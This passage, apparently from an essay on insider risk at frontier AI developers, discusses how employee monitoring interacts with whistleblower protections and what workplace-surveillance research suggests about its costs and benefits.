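Espionage secretly serves a foreign power, whereas lawful whistleblowing gives evidence of danger or wrongdoing to somebody the law recognises, such as a regulator. Owen can be a lawful whistleblower even if his motives are mixed, for example if he is angry with his manager. A leak to a journalist may serve the public without being lawful. Winner went to prison although she gave her document to the press and not to a foreign service.

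American law gives Owen some protection. California's SB 53 forbids frontier developers from retaliating against employees responsible for assessing or managing critical safety risks who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities. It also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. The law does not appear to cover contractors, and many evaluators are contractors. Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, anyone, including a contractor, may disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of the law, without being liable under trade-secret law.

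Monitoring can weaken these protections without violating them. If Owen knows that copying the file will trigger an alert and that a security officer will come to see him the next morning, he may never copy it. If he has already sent it, the company can use the log to draw up a short list of suspects. Canary traps and rules requiring approval of publications raise the same problem.

One example of this danger came in 2016, when Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, asked the bank's security team to identify the author of an anonymous letter criticising a senior recruit. British regulators fined him £642,430 in 2018. Aschenbrenner has said that OpenAI formally warned him for sharing a security memo with the board. The company later dismissed him, in 2024, over an alleged leak, and has said that the security concerns he raised did not lead to his dismissal. Outsiders can't determine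 whether they did, but employees may still conclude that raising such concerns is risky.

A developer can reduce the conflict by deciding in advance what its security team may look for. The team could be free to investigate bulk copying of files but need permission from an independent board member or outside lawyer before trying to identify a whistleblower. Contact with regulators and lawyers should not trigger an alert by itself. The internal channel could also let Owen name a document for an independent reviewer to retrieve, so that he doesn't have to copy it himself. A spy like Petra might also claim to be a whistleblower, but she would have to explain why her evidence of wrongdoing included the training code.

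### Whether monitoring creates the grievance it looks for

The strongest argument against heavy monitoring is that it may make loyal staff resentful. Grievances helped to motivate many of the spies in Herbig's study, so monitoring that causes new grievances could make staff easier to recruit.

Research on ordinary workplaces gives this worry modest support. Siegel, König and Lazar (2022) combined 70 samples and found that electronic monitoring was associated with slightly lower job satisfaction, slightly more stress and slightly more misconduct, with no gain in performance. The correlation with misconduct was about 0.09, and some of it may arise because employers watch people more closely where misconduct is already common.

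Thiel and colleagues avoided that problem by running an experiment. They gave about 200 American workers a set of tasks, told half that they were under surveillance, and offered everyone a chance to cheat. Those who thought they were being watched cheated more. The researchers argue that this is because monitored people feel less responsible for their own conduct. The effect was weaker among people who felt they were treated fairly.

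Monitoring can still prevent theft. Pierce, Snow and McAfee studied 392 American restaurants that installed software to detect staff theft, and found that detectable losses fell by about 22%. The software looked for particular kinds of suspicious transaction and did not assess employees' characters or read their messages.

None of these studies measured espionage, and somebody who pads a restaurant bill is a poor model for a trained agent. Petra's loyalties were settled before she arrived, so monitoring can't embitter her into spying, but it might embitter some of the other 4,999 people. The evidence favours closely monitoring a few valuable things, such as exports of weights, over general monitoring of what employees write and whom they meet.

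Fairness also seems to matter, and it is easy to provide. The company can tell staff what it records, how long it keeps the records and who may read them. It can apply the same rules to executives and require a second person's approval before anyone in security searches an individual's messages. An employee who triggers a false alarm should be told when the matter is closed, and the alarm should not affect her next promotion review.
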